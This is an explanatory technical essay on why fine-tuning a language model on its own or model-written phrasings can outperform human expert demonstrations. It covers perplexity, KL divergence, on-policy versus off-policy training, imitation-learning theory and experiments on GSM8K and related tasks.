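# Why a model's own phrasings can outperform expert demonstrations as supervision

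## What is compared: expert demonstrations and a model's own wording

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of this later stage is imitation. Developers collect demonstrations, each a prompt paired with a response worth copying, and adjust the model to make those responses more probable. People wrote the best early collections. Soon after ChatGPT came out, a human-written set of 10,000 examples could still be the best available, according to the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training after pretraining. Large sets written by language models now work best on most tasks.

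Models write faster and more cheaply than experts, which explains some of the change. But researchers have also found in many settings that a model learns more from an answer worded by a language model than from an expert's answer to the same question, even when the expert answers are more accurate.

One problem in GSM8K, a standard collection of school math word problems, is to find how many pages James writes in a year if he writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week. The human solution takes three short lines: 6 pages a week to each friend, 12 pages a week in all, and 624 a year. It is correct, but it includes calculator annotations, which repeat each sum inside double angle brackets and which nobody would type in a chat. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) created an alternative answer by first giving the problem to the model they were about to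 train. The model opened with a cheerful offer of help, miscounted the letters and arrived at 312. They then had GPT-4, a much stronger model, fix the mistake while changing as few words as possible. The corrected answer also reaches 624 and keeps the chatty style of the original, including the greeting.

The researchers trained copies of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 1,000 GSM8K problems. One copy learned from human solutions and solved 43.4% of the test problems. Another learned from Mistral's own answers, after GPT-4 had tried to correct their mistakes, and solved 56.2%. Mistral solved 41.3% before any of this training, so it gained about two points from the correct human solutions and about fifteen from its own repaired answers. The repaired answers were not more reliable than the human solutions, since the paper concedes that GPT-4 often failed to correct a mistake.

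Those scores are for whole training sets, not the James pair, and the two sets differ in more than style. The repaired answers are longer (177 tokens on average, against 129), lack the annotations and contain some of GPT-4's words. Working out which difference mattered requires a few technical tools.

### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. In an example from *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "blue" should get a good share of the probability after "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", and "refrigerator" almost none. Modern models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. This product becomes unmanageably small when there are many tokens, so practitioners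 add the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a fixed set of demonstrations and raises the probability of every response token in them. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 … T,

and training lowers the average of L over all the demonstrations. Pretraining uses the same formula. The one change, as the RLHF Book explains, is that the prompt's tokens drop out of the sum, so the model learns to write answers and not questions.

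Dividing L by T gives the loss per token, and the exponential of that is the perplexity. A perplexity of 6 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among six equally likely tokens. Take two three-token answers to the James problem, with made-up probabilities and each word counting as one token:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Loss | Loss per token | Perplexity |
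|---|---|---|---|---|
| He writes 624 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 | 1.61 | 0.54 | 1.71 |
| He pens 624 | 0.5, 0.02, 0.5 | 5.30 | 1.77 | 5.85 |

Both answers are right, and the entire gap comes from one verb. Real text is similar. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trace the difference between a model's own text and text from other sources to a small number of outlier tokens, often connectives and transitional words, because grammar dictates most of the other tokens.

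SFT's gradient is largest on those tokens. The slope of −log p has size 1/p, which is 50 for "pens" and 1.25 for "writes". The slope with respect to the raw score that the network computes before converting it to a probability is smaller, at 0.98 for "pens" and 0.2 for "writes". By either measure, SFT on the second answer trains the model more strongly on a synonym than on the number 624.

Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. The same human solution can have high perplexity under one model and low perplexity under another. Because models also split text into tokens differently, perplexities are directly comparable only within one model.

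### KL divergence, in both orders

Perplexity scores a particular text. For the distance between two whole habits of writing, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two sources give to the same text. The average has to run over text from one source or the other. Call the source of the demonstrations q and the model p:

forward KL: KL(q‖p) = average, over text from q, of log(q/p)

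reverse KL: KL(p‖q) = average, over text from p, of log(p/q)

Stay with the verb. Suppose human solvers put "writes" 40% of the time, "pens" 40% and something else 20%, while the model's figures are 80%, 2% and 18%. Then

KL(q‖p) = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.02) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.18) ≈ 0.94

KL(p‖q) = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.4) + 0.18 ln(0.18/0.2) ≈ 0.48

The forward figure is larger because people often use a word that the model rarely uses. A model that always wrote "writes" would have an infinite forward KL, but a reverse KL of only ln(1/0.4), about 0.92. Forward KL is called "mass-covering" because it is high when the model misses anything the source might write. Reverse KL is called "mode-seeking" because it can stay low when the model reproduces only one of the source's habits.

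SFT minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(q‖p), where q is the distribution of the training text and p is the model. Lambert shows in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that the expected loss on text from q equals the entropy of q (its unpredictability) plus KL(q‖p). Training p doesn't change the entropy of q, so it can lower the loss only by reducing the KL term. A model that imitates a human corpus therefore has to assign probability to everything in it, including calculator annotations.

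### On-policy, off-policy and merely familiar

Text sampled from a model in its current state is on-policy for that model. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. All other text is off-policy, whether it comes from a person or another model. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) also count responses from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy. Each training update changes the model, so its stored answers become less representative of what it would currently write.

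The distinction matters because a model predicts each token from the prompt and everything it has produced so far. SFT on someone else's text trains it to continue that text, so once its own answer diverges, it has to continue from partial answers it never saw in training. This gap is called distribution mismatch, and theorists have bounded how fast the resulting errors can accumulate.

"In-distribution" is a looser label that covers any text to which the model already gives fairly high probability, whoever wrote it. Low perplexity does not prove that a text could have come from the model, because a text can also be too predictable. In the example above, the model's own choices of verb have an average surprise of 0.57 (the entropy of its three options), while a text that always uses "writes" has an average of 0.22. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the entropy to the log-probability at each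 token. The resulting score averages zero on the model's own samples, and a strongly negative total suggests that the text has another author.

The probability a model gives a wording also depends on the prompt. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) warns that a model's rewording of a human solution may be natural as a reply to "rewrite this solution" but unnatural as a reply to the question alone, which is what the model gets after training.

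### Where the training text can come from

Researchers have tried many sources, and six of them cover most of the field.

| Source of the response | Who picks the words | What keeps it correct | Status for the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text, verbatim | A person | The person's expertise | Off-policy |
| Another model's answer | The other model | That model's ability, sometimes a checker | Off-policy |
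| Human answer reworded by another model | The other model | The human solution, if it survives the rewrite | Off-policy |
| Human answer reworded by the trained model | The trained model, with the human answer in its prompt | The human solution, if it survives the rewrite | Off-policy, often closer |
| The trained model's own filtered samples | The trained model | A checker that discards failures | On-policy apart from the filter, until the model changes |
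| Live samples scored by a teacher | The trained model | The teacher's verdict on each token | On-policy |

Ren and colleagues' repaired answers fall between the rows, because the model being trained wrote most of the words and GPT-4 supplied the corrections. Many studies cited for a model's "own phrasings" belong in the second or third row, where a different model wrote the words.

*Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) shows that filtering, or rejection sampling, draws from the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the model among all those that produce only acceptable answers. This is the model's own distribution, restricted to acceptable answers and rescaled to sum to one. Its divergence from the model is −ln Z, where Z is the share of samples that pass. The divergence is 1.39 if a quarter pass and 6.9 if one in a thousand passes. Human answers still have an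 obvious advantage in the second case, because a developer who draws 16 samples for such a problem will nearly always have no acceptable answer to train on.

Rewording by the model being trained is a form of self-distillation, in which one network is both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees extra information, such as a worked solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) traces the idea to Snell and colleagues in 2022 and distinguishes two versions. In one, the student trains on text the teacher wrote with the extra information, which is off-policy even though the two may have identical weights. In the other, the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it.

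On-policy distillation generalizes that second arrangement to any teacher that can assign probabilities to the student's tokens. The student writes the text, and in the version Lambert describes, each token gets a score of log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability). If the teacher has the human solvers' habits, "writes" gets a score of ln(0.4/0.8) = −0.69, and training makes the word a little less likely. "Pens" would score +3.0, but the student produces it only once in fifty tries, so training rarely reinforces it. Song and Zheng's remedy is to compare the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary at each position, not only for the token the student picked.

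### Four differences that travel together

Moving from one row of that table to another nearly always changes several things at once. For example, *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares training sets for a number puzzle that came from two other models, from the trained model's filtered first attempts, and from its revisions of its own attempts. This comparison can rank the training sets, but it does not separate the effects of at least four factors: correctness, detail, wording, and whether new text replaces the old as the model changes.

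Correctness is the easiest property to vary alone, because one author can supply both right and wrong answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Qwen3-4B attempted 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, and a checker sorted the 48,000 attempts into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong. Both sets come from the same model and the same pool of problems, but the right answers will still lean towards the easier problems unless right and wrong answers are paired by problem. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) paired them where possible. These checkers compare only final answers, so they pass bad reasoning that reaches the right number and reject good reasoning with a slip in the last line.

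Models also tend to spell out more steps than people do, and a more detailed solution may contain more to learn. Length is a rough measure of detail, since padding adds length too. To keep the level of detail roughly equal, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 expand the human solutions step by step while keeping the human phrasing, then compared these with equally detailed solutions in GPT-4's own style.

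Wording is whatever can change while the steps of a solution stay the same, such as the choice between "writes" and "pens", whether there is a greeting, or whether an equation stands alone or sits in a sentence. Experimenters isolate it by paraphrasing a fixed solution, but who does the paraphrasing still matters. The model-written solutions in *Shape of Thought* come mostly from more capable models, typically from the trained model's own family. If these solutions train the model better than human text does, the cause could be familiar wording, better explanations, or both.

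Refreshing the training data is the difference people most often overlook, because a fixed set of a model's own answers looks on-policy, and was when the model generated it. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) isolates this difference by comparing two arms that use the same amount of the model's own text and differ only in the text's age. In one arm, the current model answers each question eight times, the correct answers under 3,500 tokens become training data, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. The other arm uses the same sampling and filter, but draws the answers for 50 steps' worth of questions in advance and then trains on that fixed set.

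### What "outperform" can mean

Most studies report accuracy on new problems of the kind the model trained on, and the figures of 56.2% and 43.4% measure this. A second possible benefit is transfer to other kinds of problems, such as when training on arithmetic improves algebra. A third is retention of abilities the model already had. Training on something new can badly damage these abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a method can outperform another just by causing less of this damage.

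Transfer and retention are easy to confuse. Ren and colleagues train a model on one dataset and test it on the others, where a high score might mean that the training helped or only that it did less harm than the alternative. Comparing that score with the model's score before training shows which is true. Karan and colleagues include this baseline in their measure. After teaching a model chemistry, they report the percentage of its original performance that it retains on a broad knowledge exam and on competition mathematics, and plot this against accuracy in chemistry. A method can do well on one of these measures and poorly on the other.

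Behaviour in line with a value is harder to score. Exemplars that a developer writes to demonstrate honesty or care, unlike those for solving equations, have no answer key, so another language model usually acts as judge. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) studies models that turn broadly harmful after training on bad advice, and uses a judge to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if its coherence is above 50 and its alignment is below 30, and the main result is the share of coherent answers that are misaligned. Both the thresholds and the judge are choices made by the researchers. Lambert notes that language models favour their own generations when they grade, so a model trained on model-written answers may score somewhat higher because its answers resemble the judge's own writing.

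## Theoretical results on learning from others' text and from one's own

Imitation learning theory, which studies how a machine can copy an expert from examples, developed largely around robots and vehicles. A car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver has few examples of returning from the edge of the road, because the good driver was seldom there. Once the car drifts, it has to act in situations its training did not cover. Language models have the same problem, which is called distribution mismatch.

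### How errors compound

Suppose answers are T tokens long, each bad token carries a penalty of at most 1, and a model continuing the expert's text picks a different next token than the expert with probability ε, averaged over positions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that when this model writes by itself, its total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

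The proof is simple when the expert always makes the same choice in the same place. Until the model first departs from the expert's choices, it has written exactly what the expert would have written. The chance that it first departs at position t is therefore at most εₜ, its error rate at that position on expert text. In the worst case, that departure costs all T tokens. Summing over positions gives a bound of T(ε₁ + … + ε_T), which equals T²ε because ε is the average of the εₜ.

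With T = 200 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 40 bad tokens, although the same model would make only 0.2 errors per answer if it always continued from expert text. The loss reaches 40 only if all the errors fall on the first token, so that one answer in five goes wrong there and never recovers. If the same errors are spread evenly and the model still never recovers, the loss is about 19. Ross and colleagues also cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes, which gives about 18 for these values.

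The bound changes if ε is the error rate on text that the model wrote. Let u be the most that one departure can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose the model writes the first k tokens of a T-token answer and the expert writes the rest. Raising k by one changes who picks a single token, after text that the model wrote. This affects the total cost only if the model and the expert disagree on that token, and then it adds at most u. As k rises from 0 to T, the disagreement rates add up to Tε, so the total extra cost is at most uTε.

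For the same values and u = 1, the bound is 0.2 bad tokens. The value u = 1 applies when the cost counts disagreements with the expert, and u stays small whenever the expert could soon correct a mistake, such as a wrong sum that can be fixed on the next line. If no correction is possible, u can be as large as T, which makes the bound 40 again. Both figures are upper limits, so a model that learns from expert text may produce far fewer than 40 bad tokens. Getting ε down to 0.001 on the model's own text also takes a different kind of training.

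Ross and colleagues provide that training with an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round trains a model on expert recordings. In each later round, the current model acts, the expert gives the right action for every state the model reached, and a new model trains on all the labels collected so far. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of these models has an extra cost of at most uTε_N plus a constant, where ε_N is the lowest average error any single model could achieve on all the states collected. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss and unlimited samples in each round.

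In DAgger, the expert labels situations that the learner produces. Few people would agree to supply the next word for thousands of half-finished answers, but in on-policy distillation a teacher model does the equivalent at every token. A fixed set of the model's own filtered answers is a weaker substitute because it contains text the model might well write but no corrections for the places where the model goes wrong.

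### When length drops out

The extra factor of T was long the standard theoretical reason to expect on-policy training to win. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain SFT can avoid it. "Behavior cloning" is the robotics name for imitating fixed recordings, and with the logarithmic loss it is the same procedure as SFT. If the expert always gives the same answer to the same prompt, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

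J(expert) − J(model) ≤ 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

J is the average total reward per answer, R is the largest total reward an answer can earn, and n is the number of demonstrations. |Π| is the number of different models that training could produce, which is assumed to be finite. The bound does not depend on the answer length T. If ln(2|Π|/δ) is 100, then 8,000 demonstrations limit the shortfall to a tenth of R, whether answers are 20 or 2,000 tokens long.

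The proof works with whole answers instead of single tokens. Minimising SFT's loss means finding the model that makes the complete demonstrations most likely. A standard result then limits the distance between the model's distribution over answers and the expert's. This limits ρ, the probability that the model and the expert disagree anywhere in an answer, and therefore the shortfall, which is at most Rρ. Because the two texts are identical up to the first disagreement, ρ is the same whether the expert or the model does the writing. The proof therefore avoids the factor of T that the older analysis introduced when moving from the expert's text to the model's.

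In the running example, ρ is at most 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. If, as with maths problems, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the model loses at most 0.2 points per answer. This limit returns to 40 only if each of the 200 tokens has its own reward.

The result requires that R not grow with length and that the model use the same parameters at every position, as transformers do, since otherwise |Π| also grows with length. Most importantly, Π must contain the expert, a condition called realizability. When the expert answers the same prompt in different ways, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n instead of 1/n, but for a fixed R it still does not depend on length. Foster and colleagues also proved that no imitation method, even one that consults the expert about the learner's own attempts, can improve on these rates for every class of models.

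In experiments by Foster and colleagues, lengthening the task made little difference for a simulated walker and an Atari game. But in a toy language task that required closing a string of open brackets in the right order, the learner did worse as the strings got longer. They attribute this to the expert's behaviour becoming harder to represent at greater lengths.

Foster and colleagues also constructed a case where interaction still helps. In a two-step task, the expert's first move is random in a very complicated way and the second is simple. A learner with only recordings of the expert has to model the first move, and the more complicated that move is, the more recordings it needs. A learner using DAgger can make a different first move and learn how the expert would continue from there, which takes only a few episodes. They call this example somewhat contrived, but wording a solution is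 somewhat similar, because a model that opens a solution in its own way can learn to finish it correctly without learning how people open solutions.

### Flawed experts and limited students

Developers went on finding that on-policy distillation beat SFT, so theorists looked at what happens when the conditions fail. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, drop the assumption that the learner sees a clean expert. At each position their noisy expert acts as

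π_η = (1 − η)π* + ην,

which means that it follows a clean expert π* with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws from a noise distribution ν. The learner can consult only π_η but has to match π*. The set Π is still finite and still contains π*, and in the main results the learner knows both η and ν.

Under these assumptions, the number of demonstrations that an offline learner needs can grow like (1 − η)^(−T), the inverse of the chance that a demonstration of T tokens contains no noise. This is a worst case, but it applies to every offline method, even when the clean expert always makes the same choice. At T = 200 and η = 0.05, about one demonstration in 28,500 is noise-free. At η = 0.001, 82% are, so the problem becomes serious only when η is well above 1/T.

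Now let the model write, and let it ask the noisy expert for a choice at each position. A bad reply spoils one label and no more, because the text continues with the model's own token. For an algorithm of this kind, NAIL, Sriraman and colleagues prove that after n rounds

expected squared distance from π* ≤ C · T/(1 − η) · √(ln|Π| / n),

where C is a constant and the distance is the Hellinger distance between distributions over whole answers, which Foster and colleagues also use. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy therefore grows with T² instead of exponentially. A second algorithm handles unknown noise and removes T from the bound altogether. It requires that the clean expert is deterministic, that ν gives no token a probability above ρ, and that η is at most some α with α(1 + ρ) < 1.

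To test this, they trained small transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7 in explicit steps. With a clean teacher, most methods worked, and SFT learned fastest. With 20% noise, SFT learned nothing, and the standard forms of on-policy distillation also learned nothing, even after more than a million queries. Only the NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy. The main difference from the standard forms is that the student always writes its most probable token instead of sampling, so training on the student's own text was not enough by itself.

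Noise in this sense covers typos and slips, which human text does contain. But it explains Ren and colleagues' GSM8K results poorly, because the human solutions there were correct. A failure of realizability is a more plausible explanation, since a small model may be unable to reproduce the way an expert writes and reasons.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* by building an expert that the student could certainly imitate. They improved a model by reinforcement learning, then trained a fresh copy of the original on the improved model's answers. On a number puzzle and two sets of maths problems, SFT brought the copy to the expert's accuracy, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. When the GSM8K answers came instead from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a much stronger model that scores over 95% on GSM8K,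 SFT left the student well below its teacher's accuracy.

The text that worked so well was off-policy, though the model that wrote it started from the same weights as the student. The result also conflicts with a premise that Sriraman and colleagues take from earlier work, that on-policy distillation beats SFT even when the teacher is a model trained with reinforcement learning that shares the student's architecture. Zhang, Gai and colleagues found no such gap between the two methods in their runs.

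They prove that offline imitation has a limit when the student cannot represent its expert, even if the whole answer counts as a single step and errors therefore cannot compound. The expert may put too little probability on the answers that the student could learn. Suppose that 99% of the expert's answers to a problem use a shortcut that the student cannot learn, and 1% use a longer method that it can. A hundred demonstrations will contain about one useful example. A student that writes its own attempts will use the longer method more often, and the expert can score each attempt. This requires the expert's scores to agree with the real reward, except possibly on answers that the student cannot learn to give.

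Length matters again for such students. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, found that next-token prediction can amplify the mismatch in proportion to the length of the text, and that an efficient remedy is unlikely in the worst case. They left open whether access to the expert would help.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that on-policy interaction can let a learner represent only the expert's value function, which is the total reward to expect after each possible choice if the expert makes every later choice. If "writes" and "pens" lead to equally good answers, the two words have the same value, so the learner does not need to model which one the expert prefers. They also prove that representing the value function alone is not enough in general for an offline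 learner. In simulated control tasks, their method kept more of the expert's performance than DAgger or plain imitation when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

### The smallest change that satisfies a checker

How far training text pulls a model from its starting point is a separate question from how well the model learns a task. Karan and colleagues' result on filtering shows that, of all acceptable text, a model's own filtered samples are the closest to the model. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, prove an equation that also gives the extra distance for every other source of text.

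Fix a prompt. Let p be the model's distribution over answers and α the share of its samples that a checker accepts. Let p⁺ be the distribution of the accepted samples, which equals p/α on acceptable answers and zero elsewhere. For any distribution r that produces only acceptable answers,

KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The proof uses the fact that p = αp⁺ on every acceptable answer, so ln(r/p) = ln(r/p⁺) − ln α. Averaging over text from r gives KL(r‖p) = KL(r‖p⁺) − ln α, where −ln α is a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so KL(r‖p) is smallest exactly when r = p⁺.

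Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and a checker accepts the second and fourth. Then α is 0.35, and p⁺ gives the two accepted answers probabilities of 0.857 and 0.143. The distances below are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Training text | KL(r‖p) | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own filtered answers | 1.05 | 0 |
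| Always the second answer | 1.20 | 0.15 |
| The second and fourth equally often | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| Always the fourth answer | 3.00 | 1.95 |

Text from a person who always writes the fourth answer is almost three times as far from the model as the model's own filtered text, but text from a person who always writes the second is barely further than the minimum. In this example, human authorship adds no distance by itself. The excess comes entirely from how improbable the text is under the model.

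The gradient leads to the same conclusion. At the start of training, the average push that SFT gives to a token's raw score is the token's share in the training text minus the model's probability for it. In the earlier example, people wrote "pens" 40% of the time and the model 2%, so SFT on human text pushes "pens" up by 0.38 and "writes" down by 0.40. In the model's own unfiltered samples, the shares match the probabilities, so the average push is zero. If the samples are filtered, SFT pushes a token up or down only when choosing it changes the chance that the sample is accepted. Filtering only on the final number will therefore hardly affect the verb, unless the verb happens to correlate with whether the answer is right.

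Lee and colleagues also bound the side effects of filtering. For any score between 0 and 1, such as correctness, the average over filtered answers differs from the average over unfiltered ones by at most 1 − α, which is 0.05 if 95% of samples pass. In the four-answer example the difference could be as large as 0.65, so the bound is useful only where the model's answers are already mostly acceptable. The bound applies to the training target, and a model that fits the target imperfectly can change by more.

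Filtering alone yields little data when few samples pass, as with harmful requests that a model tends to obey. Lee and colleagues therefore put an instruction to refuse before the request, sample answers, filter them, and train on those that pass, without the instruction. Suppose the instruction changes the four probabilities to 0.05, 0.6, 0.05 and 0.3. Then 90% of samples pass, but the ratio between the two acceptable answers is 2 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. This distortion adds 0.11 nats, for a total of 1.16.

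In general, the distortion is at most ln(1 + V), where V measures how unevenly the instruction multiplies the probabilities of the acceptable answers. Here V is 0.30, so the distortion is at most 0.26. The steered text is closer to the model than a teacher's text if, averaged over all prompts, this distortion is smaller than the teacher's excess. In their experiments, the method usually made models much safer with little loss of reasoning ability. The same arithmetic applies if the prompt instead includes a human solution for the model to reword.

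### Why self-distillation may overwrite less

The equation covers one prompt at a time, but all of a model's abilities share the same weights, and forgetting appears on prompts outside the training set. *Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a theory of how training on a new task damages performance on an old one.

They treat a chain of reasoning as a walk through a graph whose nodes are statements. Statements that are easy reformulations of each other form a cluster. Moves within a cluster are trivial, and the real steps of the argument are moves between clusters. The model solves a task if its walk ends in the right cluster. In the James problem, getting from pages per letter to pages per week would be a real step, while restating a sum would be a move within a cluster.

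Both training methods start with a path drawn at random from all the correct ones. SFT trains the model on the full path, adjusting it at every node, including those with trivial moves. In self-distillation, the student generates its own path, and the teacher gets a hint that lists only the real steps of the correct path. Teacher and student then differ only at the nodes where those steps begin, and the gradient is zero at all other nodes.

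The theory makes two main assumptions. The first is that tasks with overlapping inputs can conflict over trivial moves but not over real steps. The second is that pretraining has already taught the model the trivial moves. Under this assumption, the model nearly always reaches a node from which a correct real step is possible, reaches every such node fairly often, and gives each real step a small but positive probability. The model is a single softmax layer, far simpler than a transformer.

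Both methods can then learn a single task, but they differ when a second task follows. With self-distillation, later training never lowers the probability of a correct real step that the model has already learned. With SFT, the probability of old correct paths that conflict with the new task goes to zero. If all the old correct paths were equally probable and 70% of them conflict, a model that solved the old task 90% of the time will solve it at most 27% of the time after SFT on the new one.

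Self-distillation provides this protection but also preserves some of the model's old mistakes. If pretraining left the model prone to wander to a useless node, hints about the real steps do not correct this, whereas SFT on full paths can bring the success rate close to 100%. The student also learns only from the parts of the graph it reaches. Uemura and Suzuki prove that a model that rarely enters some part of the graph can look fully trained when it starts from the usual point but still fail when it starts inside that part.

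They ran four tasks in sequence on an artificial graph. SFT sharply reduced success on the first three, while self-distillation preserved it. Qwen3-1.7B showed the same pattern when trained on algebra and then on probability. In that experiment, however, they let the hint change the teacher only at a single wrong turn and capped the change at 0.1 nats. The result is evidence that sparse corrections overwrite less, but not that ordinary hints lead to sparse corrections. A teacher with a complete human solution in its prompt may pick up the solution's style and differ from the student on many words, in which case the theorem would offer little protection. Measuring forgetting directly is a better way to test whether ordinary hints preserve earlier skills.

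### When the nearest target is a bad one

All the results on minimal change treat the original model as the point to stay close to, but staying close is only as useful as that model is good. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this explicit by treating the original model as a second teacher, so that learning from an expert becomes a compromise between the expert and the original model. With forward KL, the divergence that SFT minimises, the best compromise is the ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities. With reverse KL, which on-policy distillation commonly uses, it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one.

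Suppose a question has two possible answers, and an expert gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. If the original model is undecided and gives it 0.5, the ordinary average of the two is about 0.75 and the normalized geometric mean is 0.91. If the original model is confidently wrong and gives it only 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.50 and the geometric mean is 0.24. The geometric mean, which is the on-policy target, therefore keeps more of the expert's knowledge than the ordinary average when the original model is undecided, but less when it is confidently wrong.

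The checker can also make mistakes. If the checker in the four-answer example wrongly accepts the model's most probable answer as well, 85% of samples pass, and the distance from the original model falls from 1.05 nats to 0.16. If it accepts every answer, the distance is zero and the model has nothing to learn. Lee and colleagues note that a small divergence does not determine how well the trained model will perform.

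The divergence also doesn't depend on why a text is improbable. For the fourth answer, it is 3.00 nats whether the phrasing is odd or the phrasing is ordinary but the answer admits a mistake that the model would usually hide. In the second case, a developer who wrote the answer as an example of honesty would want the model to move toward it.

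## Experiments that keep the solution and change the wording

To find out how much wording alone matters, researchers have a language model rephrase a fixed solution, then train a separate copy of one model on each version.

### The familiarity hypothesis

The idea behind these experiments comes from Ren and colleagues, whose GSM8K results were part of a larger comparison. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B on five tasks with full human-written solutions: GSM8K, algebra problems from the MATH competition dataset, commonsense multiple-choice questions with explanations (ECQA), and two sets of short programming problems (HumanEval and MBPP). The training sets had 1,000 examples, or fewer for programming. Each model learned either from the human solutions or from answers GPT-4 wrote to the same questions without seeing the human reasoning. The table gives the percentage of test problems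 solved.

| Task | Mistral, human text | Mistral, GPT-4 text | Llama-2, human text | Llama-2, GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.4 | 59.7 | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| MATH algebra | 20.6 | 30.2 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| ECQA | 68.0 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| HumanEval | 32.3 | 36.6 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| MBPP | 27.6 | 35.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

Training on GPT-4's text produced higher scores than training on human-written solutions in all ten comparisons, but the margins varied widely. Mistral gained between 4 and 16 points. Llama gained six points on GSM8K and almost nothing on MBPP, and with text from Claude 3.5 instead of GPT-4, it scored slightly lower on HumanEval than it had with human programs. Llama already solved 12.5% of the algebra problems before this training, so it learned little algebra from either set of solutions.

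The human solutions also had much higher perplexity than GPT-4's. Under Mistral, perplexity on GSM8K was 4.5 for human text and 2.4 for GPT-4's, and on algebra it was 5.8 and 2.2. On ECQA, where people phrase their explanations in many different ways, it was 51 and 6. Ren and colleagues proposed that language models are familiar with one another's text, perhaps because their training data overlaps, and that a model learns better from familiar, in-distribution text. Under this hypothesis, a model's own words have no advantage over equally familiar words from another model.

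### Paraphrases of the same answer

Answers by two authors differ in more than wording, so Ren and colleagues also ran a test in which GPT-4 wrote both versions of each answer. It answered each question and then paraphrased its answer, under instructions not to correct anything. The researchers measured the perplexity of both versions under the model they were about to train, then put the lower-perplexity version in one training set and the other version in a second.

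On algebra, Mistral solved 30.3% of the 752 test problems after training on the low-perplexity set (average perplexity 2.1) and 23.1% after training on the high-perplexity set (average 4.7). The standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On GSM8K the scores were 60.0% and 54.7%, and they were 58.6% and 49.4% when Claude wrote the training data. Ren and colleagues made twelve such comparisons, covering two students, two authors and three tasks. Training on the low-perplexity set gave the higher score in all of them, although one margin was only 65.5% to 65.4%.

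This is the best evidence in the paper that wording matters, because both versions have the same author, every question appears in both sets, and no filter removes the hard ones. The design's weakness is that, for Claude's answers, it in effect compared first answers with rewrites of them. The low-perplexity sets have almost the same perplexity as the original, unparaphrased answers and match them in accuracy on all three tasks for both students. A model restating an answer may write strained prose or blur a step, and either could make the rewrite less useful for training. A better test would use paraphrases that make a text *more* predictable, and human solutions leave room for that.

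### The trained model's own wording

Ren and colleagues had Mistral reword the human solutions. They showed it two of its own correct answers next to the human solutions to the same problems, as examples of the style, and it then rewrote the rest of the training set. After training on the results, Mistral solved 51.0% of GSM8K problems, against 43.4% with the human originals. On ECQA it scored 69.0%, against 68.0%.

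However, small models are bad at rewriting solutions. Only 74% of Mistral's GSM8K rewrites and 24% of its algebra rewrites still ended in the right answer, and Llama-2 did so badly that the researchers left it out. They discarded the rewrites with wrong answers, so the remaining problems were probably easier than average. To control for this in algebra, they trained another copy of Mistral on the human solutions to the same 240 problems. It scored 17.4%, while the copy trained on rewrites scored 19.6%. The difference is about one standard error, and Mistral had scored 18.5% before any training.

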